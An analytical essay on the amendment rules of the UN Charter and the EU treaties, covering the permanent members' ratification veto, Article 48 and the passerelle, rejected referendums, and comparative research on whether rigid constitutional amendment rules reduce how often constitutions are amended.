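The UN has gained about eighty members since 1965, while the Security Council still has 15. The permanent members' veto has not directly blocked enlargement. In 1965 all five accepted a reform that four of them had declined to support, and no proposal to enlarge the Council has reached ratification since. Each has failed earlier, in the General Assembly, where the five have no veto.

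The Razali plan of 1997 came closest. Razali Ismail, a Malaysian diplomat who was then president of the General Assembly, proposed five new permanent seats without a veto, two for industrialised countries and one each for Africa, Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean. He also proposed four more elected seats, which would have brought the Council to 24 members. According to Lau, the Assembly would first adopt a framework resolution, then choose the five countries, and only then adopt the amendment and send it out for ratification. After another ten years, a conference would review the result.

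The first two steps of Razali's plan needed two thirds of the states present and voting, while Article 108 requires two thirds of all members. With 185 members, Article 108 required 124 votes, but if only 150 states voted, 100 votes would have been enough for the early steps. Razali hoped to settle the hardest questions before the higher threshold applied. The plan never came to a vote, and in 1998 the Assembly ruled out the lower threshold by resolving to take no decision on Council reform without the votes of two thirds of all its members.

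Lau blames the plan's failure on divisions among the smaller states rather than on the veto. None of the five permanent members opposed enlarging the Council in 1997. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all wanted at least Japan and Germany as permanent members, partly to share the costs. China did not oppose new permanent seats, though it was willing to settle for more elected ones in the meantime. The smaller states had voted as a bloc in 1963, when Washington and Moscow were competing for their support. By 1997 that bloc had broken up, and regional rivals were trying to keep each other out. Italy opposed a permanent seat for Germany, and Pakistan opposed one for India.

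This is good evidence that other members can stop a reform without help from the five, but it doesn't show that the five would have ratified. Supporting enlargement carries little risk for a government that expects others to prevent it. The United States also wanted no more than 21 seats at the time, and Razali proposed 24. Permanent members' opposition was more open in 2005, when China and the United States came out against a plan drafted by Germany, Japan, India and Brazil that would have given each of those four a permanent seat. But the African Union and a group led by Italy and Pakistan had rival drafts, and the Assembly voted on none of the three.

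The same disagreements have continued in the formal negotiations on Council reform, which began in 2009. In the Pact for the Future, which the Assembly adopted in September 2024, states promised to make the Council more representative and to treat Africa's lack of a permanent seat as an injustice to correct first. That month the United States said it supported two permanent seats for African states, but without a veto. The African Union's position is that new permanent members must have the veto for as long as the existing ones do. In 2025 the Assembly carried the talks over into its 2025–26 session, still without a single draft text to negotiate from.

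The gridlock interval here has two causes. African states have 54 votes, only 11 short of the 65 that can block any amendment, so a plan they reject has little chance even if all five permanent members like it. But a plan that gives African states vetoes would almost certainly fail at ratification. The veto explains why no amendment has ever weakened the veto itself, and why few governments bother to draft one, much better than it explains why the Council has 15 seats rather than 20 or 25.

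Some reformers have therefore turned to Article 109. A coalition of civil-society groups has campaigned since 2024 for a review conference, and President Lula of Brazil raised the idea at the UN in September of that year. A conference could repeat the approach of 1963, when a large majority adopted a text over the objections of the great powers and then waited for them to accept it. That worked for an amendment that added four seats without threatening anyone's veto, but the five permanent members would have far less reason to accept one that took their veto away.

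### Change without amendment

Parts of the Charter have changed without ratification. Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for all Council decisions except procedural ones. Read literally, this wording means that a permanent member should block a decision by abstaining, since it has not concurred. But since the UN's first years, the Council has allowed decisions to pass despite such abstentions. In February 1961, for example, it adopted a resolution on the Congo with France and the Soviet Union abstaining.

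South Africa later challenged this practice before the International Court of Justice, arguing that a resolution about Namibia was invalid because permanent members had abstained. In 1971 the court rejected the argument, finding that UN members had generally accepted the practice and that it had continued unchanged after Article 27 was amended in 1965. The amendment raised the number of votes required from seven to nine but kept the words "concurring votes".

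The five permanent members had good reason to accept that an abstention is not a veto, because this lets each of them express disapproval without blocking a resolution. It also means that, since the Council was enlarged in 1965, the ten elected members can pass a resolution while all five permanent members abstain. Before then, the six elected members could not reach the required seven votes alone. Amendments to the Charter, however, need ratification by all five, so a permanent member can block one simply by failing to ratify it.

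Two of the five seats have also changed hands. Article 23 still names the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics as permanent members. In October 1971 the Assembly voted by 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to recognise the government in Beijing as China's only lawful representative and to expel the delegates from Taiwan. The United States voted against. The Assembly treated this as a question of who represented an existing member, so no amendment was necessary and no veto applied. When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, President Boris Yeltsin informed the UN that Russia would continue its membership. No state formally objected, and Russia took the seat.

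The Chinese case shows a weakness in the veto, because the Assembly, which votes on amendments, also voted to replace one of the ratifiers. The Taiwan government had seen this danger coming. A motion to seat Beijing had lost by only 48 votes to 37 in 1961, and another tied at 47 in 1965. Lau thinks this danger is why the Republic of China was the only permanent member to vote for a larger Security Council, because it could not risk offending the African and Asian states that might soon decide its future. It had the same legal veto as the United States but little freedom to use it.

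### The case for the veto and the objection from equality

The founders wanted the great powers inside the organisation. The United States had never joined the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and Japan, Germany and Italy had walked out of it. The United States or the Soviet Union might soon have left the UN if other states could rewrite its charter over their objections, and the UN could not enforce peace against a great power anyway. At the founding conference in San Francisco in 1945, middle-sized states led by Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, objected to the veto over both Council decisions and amendments. They gave way after the American senator Tom Connally told them that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but that they would also have torn up the Charter. Twenty years later, Johnson complained that the veto had been abused but still called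 it "a wise and realistic feature" of the Charter.

An obvious objection to the veto is that the Charter bases the UN on the sovereign equality of its members. In the debate of December 1963, Cameroon's delegate complained that the great powers' possible veto was all that stood in the way of a just solution. Algeria's delegate said that the states which had drawn up the Charter were trying to impose their will on countries that had not been members at the time. A committee at the founding conference in San Francisco had declared that a state need not remain in the UN if an amendment changed its rights without its consent, or if an amendment won the necessary majority but failed at ratification. But leaving is a much weaker remedy than a veto, particularly for a small country that would lose more by its departure than the UN would.

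The founders' argument also supports a narrower veto than the one they wrote. It is a good reason to require a great power's agreement before an amendment imposes new obligations on it or takes away its seat. Article 108 goes further and requires all five permanent members to consent to every amendment, including one that corrected a required number of votes from seven to nine.

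## Ratification by every member state in the European Union

All 27 members of the European Union can veto amendments to its charter, whereas the UN Charter gives five states that power. The EU's charter consists mainly of two treaties, the Treaty on European Union and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which contains most of the rules on what the EU may do and how it votes. Article 48 of the first treaty governs amendments to both.

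The European Council brings together the national leaders. The Council of the EU, usually called "the Council", is a separate body made up of national ministers. It passes laws, in most areas jointly with the directly elected European Parliament. The European Commission is the EU's executive and drafts most of those laws.

### Three procedures in Article 48

Under the ordinary procedure, any national government, the Parliament or the Commission can propose an amendment. The European Council then decides by simple majority, 14 of the 27 leaders, whether to take it further. If they agree to, a Convention of national and European parliamentarians, government representatives and members of the Commission makes recommendations. For a small change, the leaders can skip the Convention if Parliament agrees. A conference of all 27 governments then settles the text by "common accord", so any one of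 them can block it. Every state must then ratify the result under its own constitution.

In most countries, ratification requires a vote in parliament. In Denmark, a transfer of powers to the EU needs the votes of five sixths of the members of parliament, or else a referendum. In Ireland, since a Supreme Court judgment of 1987, a treaty that significantly changes the EU's scope or aims needs a constitutional amendment, which only the voters can approve. If four fifths of the states have ratified an amendment after two years and others have run into difficulties, the matter goes back to the European Council under Article 48. The leaders can only discuss it, and the amendment still cannot enter into force until all 27 states have ratified it.

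The simplified procedure covers the EU's internal policies, such as the single market and agriculture, and cannot give the EU new powers. The European Council adopts the change unanimously, without a Convention or a conference. Every state must still approve it under its own constitution, so the procedure shortens the drafting but keeps the national vetoes. In March 2011 the leaders used it to add one short paragraph confirming that the euro countries could set up a permanent rescue fund. The paragraph took effect in May 2013, after the Czech president Václav Klaus, who had refused to sign it, left office.

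The passerelle clause (French for "footbridge") allows a change in how ministers vote without a full treaty change. Where the treaties require the Council to decide unanimously, the national leaders in the European Council can let it decide by qualified majority instead, which takes 55% of the states with 65% of the population. The leaders must agree to this unanimously, and a majority of all members of the European Parliament must consent. The leaders must also notify the national parliaments, and an objection from any one of them within six months stops the change. Decisions on defence must remain unanimous.

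Unlike an ordinary amendment, a passerelle decision can go through even if a national parliament does nothing. Germany has given up this advantage, because its law forbids the government to agree to such a decision until parliament has passed an act approving it. Foreign policy has a separate passerelle, in Article 31, which requires only the leaders' unanimous agreement.

| Procedure | Who proposes | Who must agree | How one country can stop it |
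|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A government, the Parliament or the Commission | 14 leaders to begin; all 27 governments on the text; all 27 states to ratify | Its government refuses the text, or its parliament or voters refuse to ratify |
| Simplified | The same | All 27 leaders; all 27 states to approve | Its leader votes no, or its parliament or voters refuse to approve |
| Passerelle (Article 48) | The European Council | All 27 leaders; a majority of all members of the European Parliament | Its leader votes no, or its parliament objects within six months; Article 48 gives voters no say |

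### Why unanimity protects itself

Allowing 22 states, for example, to amend the treaties would require an amendment to Article 48, which all 27 would have to ratify. The passerelle can't remove this requirement, because it also needs unanimity and applies only to votes of ministers in the Council, while treaty amendments come from a conference of governments. Even if the leaders moved every possible subject to majority voting, one state could still block any change to the treaties.

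The former MEP Andrew Duff (2023) writes in *Towards common accord?* that the unanimity requirement has made the passerelle "inoperable". Under Article 353 of the second treaty, the passerelle also cannot be used for the EU's revenue, its long-term budget, the procedure for penalising a state that breaches the EU's values, or the "flexibility clause", which lets the EU act where the treaties have not given it a specific power.

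Still, governments have often given up vetoes by unanimous agreement. The Single European Act of 1986 introduced majority voting for most of the laws needed to create the single market. Margaret Thatcher disliked giving up British vetoes, but she accepted majority voting because she wanted the market and expected other countries to obstruct it. Later treaties extended majority voting to dozens of other subjects. A state may give up its veto if every other state does too, especially in a package that contains something it wants.

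### What happened after a refusal

Since 1992, voters have rejected treaties on the EU's core rules in five referendums. These referendums covered four treaties, because France and the Netherlands rejected the same one. Each of the four, or its successor, eventually took effect.

| Refusal | Treaty | No vote | Turnout | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2 June 1992 | Maastricht | 50.7% | 83.1% | 56.7% voted Yes on 18 May 1993 |
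| Ireland, 7 June 2001 | Nice | 53.9% | 34.8% | 62.9% voted Yes on 19 October 2002 |
| France, 29 May 2005 | Constitution for Europe | 54.7% | 69.4% | Parliament ratified the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 |
| Netherlands, 1 June 2005 | Constitution for Europe | 61.5% | 63.3% | Parliament ratified the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 |
| Ireland, 12 June 2008 | Lisbon | 53.4% | 53.1% | 67.1% voted Yes on 2 October 2009 |

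Denmark and Ireland voted again after receiving concessions. Danish voters had rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the EU and planned a single currency, by about 46,000 votes. Two days later, the other member states' foreign ministers ruled out reopening the text. At a summit in Edinburgh in December 1992, the leaders agreed that Denmark would stay out of the single currency, common defence and parts of police and justice cooperation, and that EU citizenship would not replace Danish citizenship. Because the treaty's wording did not change, no other state had to ratify it again.

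These exemptions had lasting effects. Danish voters rejected the euro in 2000, and Denmark still has its own currency. It kept the defence exemption until 2022, when two thirds of voters chose to end it a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Ireland received much less in 2002. The other leaders acknowledged in a declaration that the Nice Treaty, which prepared the EU's institutions for ten or more new members, did not threaten Irish military neutrality. The government also added to the Irish constitution a ban on joining an EU common defence without a referendum. These concessions probably changed few minds. The No side won about 529,000 votes in 2001 and 535,000 in 2002, while the Yes vote doubled from 453,000 to 906,000. The government won mainly by getting more of its supporters to vote.

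After Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty, Ireland obtained a concession that affected every member state. The treaty would have cut the European Commission in 2014 from one member per state to two thirds of that number, unless EU leaders unanimously decided otherwise. The leaders promised to keep one member per state, which they could do without amending the treaty. They also gave Ireland guarantees on tax, neutrality and abortion. In the second Lisbon referendum, the No vote fell from 862,000 to 595,000. The concessions may not have been the main reason, because the financial crisis had struck between the two votes and made many people more anxious about Ireland's place in the EU.

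The last state or official to withhold consent, known as a hold-out, can seek concessions even when voters have not rejected a treaty. In October 2009 the Lisbon Treaty lacked only the signature of Czech President Klaus. He demanded that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights apply differently to the Czech Republic, because he feared property claims by Germans expelled after the Second World War. EU leaders promised him a protocol, and he signed within days. A later Czech government dropped the request.

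French and Dutch voters rejected the Constitution for Europe, which would have replaced the existing treaties with a single document. Britain and several other governments then suspended their own ratification. EU leaders waited two years and then put most of the institutional changes into the Lisbon Treaty, which amended the old treaties. They dropped the word "constitution", the articles on the flag and anthem, and the title of EU foreign minister. France had "free and undistorted competition" removed from the list of the EU's aims, though a protocol kept the principle, and the Dutch won more time and influence for national parliaments examining draft laws. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who had chaired the Convention that drafted the constitution, said that the new treaty contained the same tools in a different order. France and the Netherlands ratified it without holding referendums.

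The most recent case of complete abandonment is the European Defence Community, a plan for a common army that six states signed in 1952. In August 1954 the French National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 to end its debate on the treaty without ratifying it. Four of the other five states had already ratified. Nobody asked the Assembly to vote again. Instead, West Germany joined NATO in May 1955 and recruited its first soldiers that November. The other governments could get most of what they wanted through NATO, and a common army without France made little sense.

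A hold-out's bargaining power therefore depends partly on how badly the other states need its participation. They could easily exempt Denmark from the single currency, but they could hardly exempt France from a new constitution. Its power also depends on whether the others can meet its demands without changing the text. Any new wording would need ratification by all 27 states, and those that had already consented could raise demands of their own. This is why most concessions took the form of exemptions, declarations and promises.

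### The Fiscal Compact

A government that holds out may also get nothing. In December 2011, during the euro crisis, Germany and France wanted to write stricter budget rules into the EU treaties. David Cameron, the British prime minister, would agree only in return for safeguards for Britain's financial industry. The other leaders refused, and he vetoed the amendment. On 2 March 2012, 25 of the then 27 members, all except Britain and the Czech Republic, signed a separate treaty, whose budget rules became known as the Fiscal Compact.

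The Fiscal Compact avoided another veto by requiring ratification from only twelve of the seventeen euro countries and applying only to states that had ratified it. When Ireland held a referendum in May 2012, a No could not have stopped the others. But Ireland would have lost access to new loans from the euro countries' permanent rescue fund, which would lend only to states that had ratified the compact. On those terms, Irish voters approved it in the first referendum, with 60.3% voting Yes. The treaty took effect on 1 January 2013.

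The signatories agreed to keep their structural deficits, which exclude the effects of the economic cycle, within 0.5% of GDP, or 1% if their debt was low. They could do this without Article 48 because each was promising something about its own budget. They could not change the EU's own rules, since the compact applies only as far as it is compatible with EU law. It could not alter how the Council votes on penalties for excessive deficits, so the euro countries promised each other to support the Commission's proposals in such cases unless a qualified majority of them objected. The signatories also could not give the Commission a new right to take a state to court over the compact, so the other signatories have to bring the case.

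So the detour worked where national governments could act themselves. Governments could not use it to change the size of the Commission or the powers of the Parliament, because these exist only under the EU treaties.

### Parliament's proposals and the leaders' silence

The last major treaty revision, the Lisbon Treaty, took effect in December 2009. On 22 November 2023 the European Parliament (2023) adopted a resolution that proposed a long list of amendments and asked EU leaders to call a Convention as soon as possible. Parliament wanted many more decisions by qualified majority, the right to propose laws itself, a Commission of no more than 15 members, and an end to the unanimity requirement for penalising states that breach the EU's values. The resolution passed by 291 votes to 274, with 44 abstentions.

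The European Council has not called a Convention. In July 2025 Marie Bjerre, the European affairs minister of Denmark, which then chaired the Council, told MEPs that the governments lacked "the necessary support" even to begin institutional discussions. She also said there was no unanimity for using the passerelle, which could apply in 67 cases. Sandro Gozi, an Italian MEP, replied that a simple majority is enough to start, according to Agence Europe's *Lack of unanimity in EU Council prevents any revision of European Treaties*.

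Gozi was right about the law, and a majority might be found. In May 2022 thirteen governments, including Denmark's, publicly opposed a hasty start to treaty change. The other fourteen were just enough for a majority, if all their leaders were willing. But a leader who expects one of the 27 states to refuse the result has little reason to spend years negotiating it. The ratification veto therefore discourages governments from using a majority to start the procedure, much as the prospect of refusal by the Privy Council shapes what British chartered bodies put to a vote.

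The leaders have asked for studies instead. In December 2025 they again asked the Commission to present its review of internal reforms, which it had already postponed at least twice, according to European Western Balkans' *European Council invites the Commission to present pre-enlargement policy reviews* (2025). In September 2026, Duff complained that the leaders had even refused to appoint a group of outside experts to consider the options.

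### The push for the passerelle in 2026

Because treaty change looked out of reach, the Commission turned to the passerelle clause, which needs no ratification. Bion, in *Maroš Šefčovič advocates acting without changing European treaties*, reports that Šefčovič, the commissioner for relations between the EU institutions, told Parliament in May 2026 that the EU should use the clause, including in foreign policy, rather than wait.

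Around the start of September, a similar appeal came from eleven governments, including Germany, France and Spain and smaller states such as Luxembourg, Finland and Denmark. Their letter, as Nuttall (2026) describes it in *11 EU members push to curb foreign policy vetoes*, called for the EU to examine where it could move to majority voting. In the meantime, they said, governments that block a decision should give valid reasons and should not link it to "essentially unrelated" issues. Hungary had made such a link under Viktor Orbán when it blocked a €90 billion loan to Ukraine because of a dispute over an oil pipeline. These principles would restrain a government that accepted them, but it would keep its legal right to refuse.

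The Commission finally published its review on 6 October. It concluded that the EU could admit more members under the existing treaties, and it recommended using the passerelle for sanctions, tax fraud and fiscal measures in energy policy. The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026) also describes a proposal to write safeguards into future accession treaties, which in the most serious cases could suspend a new member's vote in the Council. Current members may accept this more readily than the passerelle, since it would limit only the newcomers' vetoes.

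The review changed little at first. On 15 October the leaders "took note" of it and agreed that the EU should advance its own reforms, according to Europa Press' *Los líderes europeos defienden reformar la UE para prepararla a su ampliación* (2026). The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026) found no sign of a new approach in their conclusions. In Euronews' *EU Commission throws down the gauntlet on reforming the bloc* (2026), diplomats had already said that national governments were unlikely to agree.

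### Should one state be able to refuse?

The case for unanimity begins with the fact that EU law takes precedence over national law and national courts apply it directly. When an amendment gives the EU a new power, voters in each country lose some control over their own laws. Estonia has about 0.3% of the EU's population. If a majority of states could amend the treaties over its objection, Estonians could be bound by rules they had never accepted, made by governments they could not vote out. National ratification means that each country's own parliament or voters must accept the loss of control before the amendment takes effect.

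Small states have particular reason to value the veto because they have little weight in a majority vote. Nuttall notes that they have traditionally seen unanimity as protection against the largest members, and that none of the three Baltic states signed the September letter. EUalive's *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the desert* (2026) argues that "constructive abstention", which lets a dissenting state stand aside while the others act, cannot replace a sovereign government's right to refuse a common position. The abstaining state does not have to carry out the decision, but the EU still acts in its name. In the same outlet's *CFSP* (2026), Jan Muś calls the veto a symptom of deeper differences between the member states. On that view, majority voting would make it easier to outvote countries with unusual interests but would not change those interests.

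Opponents can appeal to democracy too. In 2001 about 529,000 Irish voters held up a treaty covering nearly 380 million people, outweighing the consent of fourteen other countries. A veto also lets a government demand unrelated concessions, as Hungary did. The European Commission (2026) warns that in a larger EU a single state will be more likely to block a decision. According to veto player theory, a new member can make unanimous agreement harder but never easier.

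The referendums also raise doubts about how well unanimity protects voters. Danish and Irish voters had to vote twice, and the French and Dutch got a similar treaty without a second referendum. The repeat votes are defensible because the concessions were real and voters were free to refuse again. Ratification by the French and Dutch parliaments is harder to defend on democratic grounds, although both had the legal right to ratify.

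The argument from consent seems strongest for amendments that give the EU new powers. It is weaker for the passerelle, because the states have already agreed to let the EU act on the subject and to let their leaders change the voting rule. But a country may have agreed to EU powers over tax only because it had a veto. For Ireland or Luxembourg, which have attracted companies with low taxes, losing that veto could matter more than many new EU powers would.

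### Letting four fifths of the states decide

Duff proposes a compromise in Verfassungsblog's *If Enlargement Fails, So Will the Union* (2026). Four fifths of the leaders, representing at least two thirds of the EU's population, could trigger the passerelle with the European Parliament's consent. In a union of 27, that means 22 states, so up to five could be outvoted. Article 7 already requires a four-fifths majority of states to declare a clear risk that a member will seriously breach the EU's values. Duff would also abolish the exclusions in Article 353 and the right of a single national parliament to block use of the passerelle. National parliaments could still object to individual draft laws on the ground that the matter should be handled nationally.

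As Duff describes them, the draft amendments that Parliament's constitutional committee prepared in 2023 would have gone further by letting a qualified majority of leaders trigger the passerelle, but less far by still letting any national parliament veto it. Governments would lose their individual vetoes, but a government with a loyal majority at home could often get its parliament to object instead, which Duff's version prevents.

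It would not treat large and small states alike, though. Germany and France together have slightly more than a third of the EU's population, so they could still block a switch. The six smallest states, with less than 2% of the population, could also block one, but only if all six opposed it. A small country with an unusual interest would lose the protection it has now.

Duff thinks the leaders could start the change by simple majority, without a Convention, and then send it to national parliaments, "avoiding feckless plebiscites". But each state's constitution determines how it ratifies. Removing the national veto over tax or foreign policy could well require a referendum in Ireland, and in Denmark too if it transferred new powers and fewer than five sixths of the Danish parliament agreed. All 27 states, including those the four-fifths rule was meant to stop from blocking the rest, would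 have to ratify the rule before it could take effect.

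## Whether hard amendment rules reduce amendment in practice

The UN Charter has not changed since 1973, and the EU's treaties have had no major revision since 2009. Both organisations have very demanding amendment rules, but two cases are too few to show how much the rules account for the lack of change. National constitutions offer a better test, because there are far more of them and their rules differ widely. Scholars have compared them for decades and still disagree about how much the written rules affect how often constitutions are amended.

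Donald Lutz's influential 1994 study, as Tsebelis describes it, compared 82 constitutions, those of the fifty American states and 32 countries. Lutz scored how hard each was to amend, mainly by the size of the majority it required, and concluded that harder procedures went with fewer amendments.

Other scholars built their own indexes of amendment difficulty, based on thresholds, the number of bodies that had to agree, or delays. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found little agreement among these indexes about which constitutions are hard to amend. Only three pairs of indexes had a correlation above 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement, and one pair had a negative correlation.

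### Rules or habits

Ginsburg and Melton tested whether amendment rules predict how often countries amend their constitutions, using 790 past and present constitutions from democracies and dictatorships. They looked separately at the voting threshold, the number of actors who had to approve and several other features. None had a statistically significant effect, and higher thresholds were even associated with more amendments.

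They found a better predictor in "amendment culture", meaning a country's shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable, whatever the subject. Nobody had surveyed these attitudes across countries, so they used the rate at which each country had amended its previous constitution as a proxy. A country on its first constitution scored zero, the same as a country that had never amended its previous one.

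Political habits affect constitutional amendment in some countries. The British Parliament can change any constitutional rule by ordinary law, but Contiades and Fotiadou (2016) argue in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* that political self-restraint holds it back. They also describe a Greek rule that failed to work as its drafters intended. Two successive parliaments must approve an amendment, with a general election in between to give the people a say. But Greeks vote on the parties' general programmes, so the election mostly adds delay, and the parties' distrust of one another is a bigger obstacle to amendment.

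Contiades and Fotiadou reject Ginsburg and Melton's use of a single past amendment rate to measure culture. They argue that the attitudes of judges and politicians may matter as well as those of citizens, and they don't think one rate can capture all of these. They also doubt that the rate means the same thing in a democracy as in a dictatorship.

In *Changing the Rules*, Tsebelis (2025) objects that the past amendment rate may itself reflect the rules. Countries often copy the amendment procedure from their old constitution into the new one. Among countries that had replaced one democratic constitution with another, he found that most had kept exactly the same level of rigidity. If a strict rule made amendments rare under both constitutions, the old rate would predict the new one even if culture had no effect.

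Including the past amendment rate in the analysis can also hide the effects of other things that persist over time, such as the amendment rule. Tsebelis demonstrated this with 100 invented cases. He set the true effects of three features of the rule at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, added an influence that the analysis left out, and included the past rate as Ginsburg and Melton had. The estimates for the three features were −0.58, 0.10 and −0.01, and the estimate for the past rate was too high. Ginsburg and Melton's method can therefore miss a real effect, although this doesn't prove that it did.

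The case for culture rests on surveys as well as past amendment rates. In *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, Tarabar and Young (2019) used survey-based measures for up to 128 constitutional episodes in 54 countries and found more amendments in individualistic societies and fewer in societies that dislike uncertainty. But as Blake, Cozza and colleagues (2023) point out in *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates*, the surveys covered employees of IBM subsidiaries in the 1960s and 1970s, which makes them a doubtful guide to whole countries.

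### How Tsebelis scores a constitution

Tsebelis measures rigidity by adding up the share of votes an amendment needs in each elected body that must approve it, such as the legislature, an elected president or regional governments, and in a referendum if one is required. A second chamber raises the score only to the extent that its party make-up differs from the first chamber's, because two chambers with the same make-up would probably vote the same way. A minor hurdle, such as a quorum or a delay, adds 0.01, and an alternative procedure subtracts 0.01.

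| Procedure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of one chamber | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Two thirds of one chamber | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Germany: two thirds of both chambers | 2/3 × 1.281, plus 0.01 for counting all members, not just those present | 0.86 |
| Simple majority of one chamber, then a referendum | 0.5 + 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Greece: three fifths in one parliament and a simple majority in the other | 0.6 + 0.5 | 1.10 |

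An index of amendment difficulty should count both vote thresholds and approving bodies, because the people who write constitutions tend to use one in place of the other. Among countries where only one body must approve an amendment, 89% require at least two thirds of its votes, compared with 52% of countries where three bodies must approve. An index based on thresholds alone would therefore make many constitutions with several approving bodies look easy to amend.

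### What the index predicts

In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, Tsebelis applied the index to 94 democracies. For each country, he calculated the share of its democratic years in which it amended its current constitution. The average was 28%.

When a country's rigidity was one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) higher, its amendment rate was about a third of a standard deviation lower. The p-value was 0.0003, so a pattern at least this strong would appear about three times in 10,000 if rigidity and amendment were unrelated.

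This is good evidence that rigidity and amendment rates are related, but the relationship is weak. Squaring the estimate of −0.335 gives about 0.11, so rigidity accounts for only about 11% of the variation in amendment rates between countries. Ginsburg and Melton could therefore be wrong that the rules have no effect but right that other factors explain most of the variation.

Tsebelis expects strict rules to be enough to make amendments rare, but lax rules only to make them possible, because somebody must still want to change the constitution. Countries with strict rules should therefore have a low average amendment rate and differ little from one another, while those with lax rules should have a higher average and differ a lot. For example, India and Spain are both among the least rigid sixth of countries on his index, but India's amendment rate is more than ten times Spain's, according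 to Blake and colleagues.

Strict amendment rules are sufficient for rare amendment, so frequent amendment requires lax rules. But strict rules are not necessary for rare amendment, since Spain lacks them and still rarely amends its constitution. The publisher's summary of *Changing the Rules* mistakenly calls strict provisions a "necessary condition" for rare amendment.

Rigidity should also matter more for important amendments, because fewer people have a reason to resist a minor correction, such as the one the UN made to Article 109. Tsebelis therefore asked experts on each country to sort its amendments into three categories. The top category, which he calls fundamental in the later book, includes amendments that introduced a new class of rights or transformed relations between branches of government. The second covers significant but less far-reaching changes, and the third covers everything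 else. These ratings are rough, since some countries had only one rater and Tsebelis rated the amendments himself where nobody replied.

*Changing the Rules* repeats the analysis for 103 democracies. The table below uses its estimates to calculate the effect of adding 0.5 to the index, which is equivalent to requiring one more approval by simple majority, such as a referendum. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and variance measures how much countries differ from one another.

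| Amendments counted | Average share of years with an amendment | Predicted change with one more approval | Predicted change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 15 percentage points lower (7 to 23) | 37% smaller, but not statistically significant |
| Significant and fundamental | 12% | 8 points lower (3 to 12) | 64% smaller |
| Fundamental only | 4% | 3 points lower (0.5 to 5) | 94% smaller |

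For all three groups, one more required approval is associated with a drop of more than half from the average rate, though the ranges are wide. The variance also shrinks most for fundamental amendments, as Tsebelis predicted. This is partly because a rate cannot fall below zero, so countries that hardly ever pass such amendments cannot differ much.

The results also depend somewhat on which countries the analysis includes. Tsebelis repeated it with measures of political trust, group membership and civic activism, which were available for only 57 democracies. More rigid constitutions still had fewer amendments, but in two of the four versions covering all amendments, the relationship was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

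Blake and colleagues, who introduced those measures into the debate, also accounted for each constitution's length, since longer ones tend to need more amendments. They found that rigid rules reduce amendment, while political trust and civic activism increase it. In their view, amendment rules make a change harder to organise and negotiate, and an active, trusting society can overcome that difficulty more easily. If they are right, Tsebelis can be right about rules, and Ginsburg and Melton can also be right that something else in a society matters.

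### Is the effect due to outside approval?

These estimates don't isolate the effect of an outside ratifier. On the index, a simple majority in one chamber followed by a referendum scores 1, and a unanimous vote in one chamber would score the same, even though only the referendum could stop an amendment that the whole chamber supports.

The index also misses some kinds of outside approval. Tsebelis counts only elected bodies, so a ratifier like the Privy Council would not add its approval threshold to the score. He gives a referendum the same weight whether or not voters are likely to disagree with the legislature. He also ignores special procedures for particular articles, so his estimates describe a country's main amendment procedure and cannot show how well a stricter rule protects a single entrenched clause.

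Ginsburg and Melton separated thresholds from approving bodies. The number of actors who had to approve was the only feature of the procedure with an effect in the expected direction, with more actors associated with fewer amendments. But this effect, like the others, was not statistically significant.

The best evidence on proposal and ratification as separate stages comes from the American states. In every state except Delaware, voters must approve the amendments that the legislature proposes. Blake and colleagues analysed the two stages separately in 47 states from 1987 to 2009. Whether a legislature needed a simple majority or two thirds made no reliable difference to how many amendments it proposed, but referendum rules did affect how many amendments voters ratified.

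This fits the idea that an outside body is harder to get past than a higher threshold, but the support is weak. All these states had a referendum, so the comparison is only between stricter and looser referendum rules and does not show what would happen if a state without a referendum introduced one. It could also miss part of the voters' influence, because legislators may never propose amendments they expect voters to reject.

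Blake and colleagues also followed 80 democracies over time. Rigidity changed in only 16 of them, and some of that change came from shifts in how fragmented the legislature was among parties, which their version of the index includes. In all 16, an amendment became less likely as rigidity rose. The researchers take this as a sign that divisions between legislative chambers make amendment harder, as veto player theory predicts. But a second chamber usually contains the same parties as the first, so it is a poor proxy for a fully outside ratifier.

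None of these studies compares similar charters with and without an outside ratifier. The national data make it plausible that requiring another body's consent reduces amendment, but they don't show how much of the reduction comes from the body being outside.

### Flexibility and how long constitutions last

A country can also get around a strict amendment rule by replacing its constitution. In 1890 the political scientist John Burgess argued that the amending clause helps determine whether a state develops peacefully or alternates between stagnation and revolution. On this view, people who cannot amend a constitution may eventually overthrow it.

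Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton tested this idea in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). In passages that Tsebelis quotes, they report that ease of amendment strongly predicts how long a constitution lasts. More flexible constitutions are less likely to be replaced, up to a point, after which the risk rises again. The risk was lowest at about 0.54 on their scale, which is India's score.

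Tsebelis doubts the second half of this finding. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton measured flexibility partly by how often countries actually amended their constitutions, so their score reflects politics as well as rules. They also included authoritarian regimes, where frequent amendment may mean that the constitution restrains nobody. Tsebelis suspects that in democracies, easier amendment simply helps a constitution last.

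His own evidence for this is thin. Among constitutions more than a century old, he counts six with low rigidity, including those of Norway and the Netherlands, and three with high rigidity, those of the United States, Canada and Austria. But his data cover only constitutions in force in 2013, and he acknowledges that he would also need data on replaced constitutions to estimate how long constitutions last.

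Both sides agree that very rigid constitutions are at greater risk than moderately flexible ones. If the same is true of other charters, a ratifier who refuses every change makes the members more likely to abandon the charter, which would also end the ratifier's veto.

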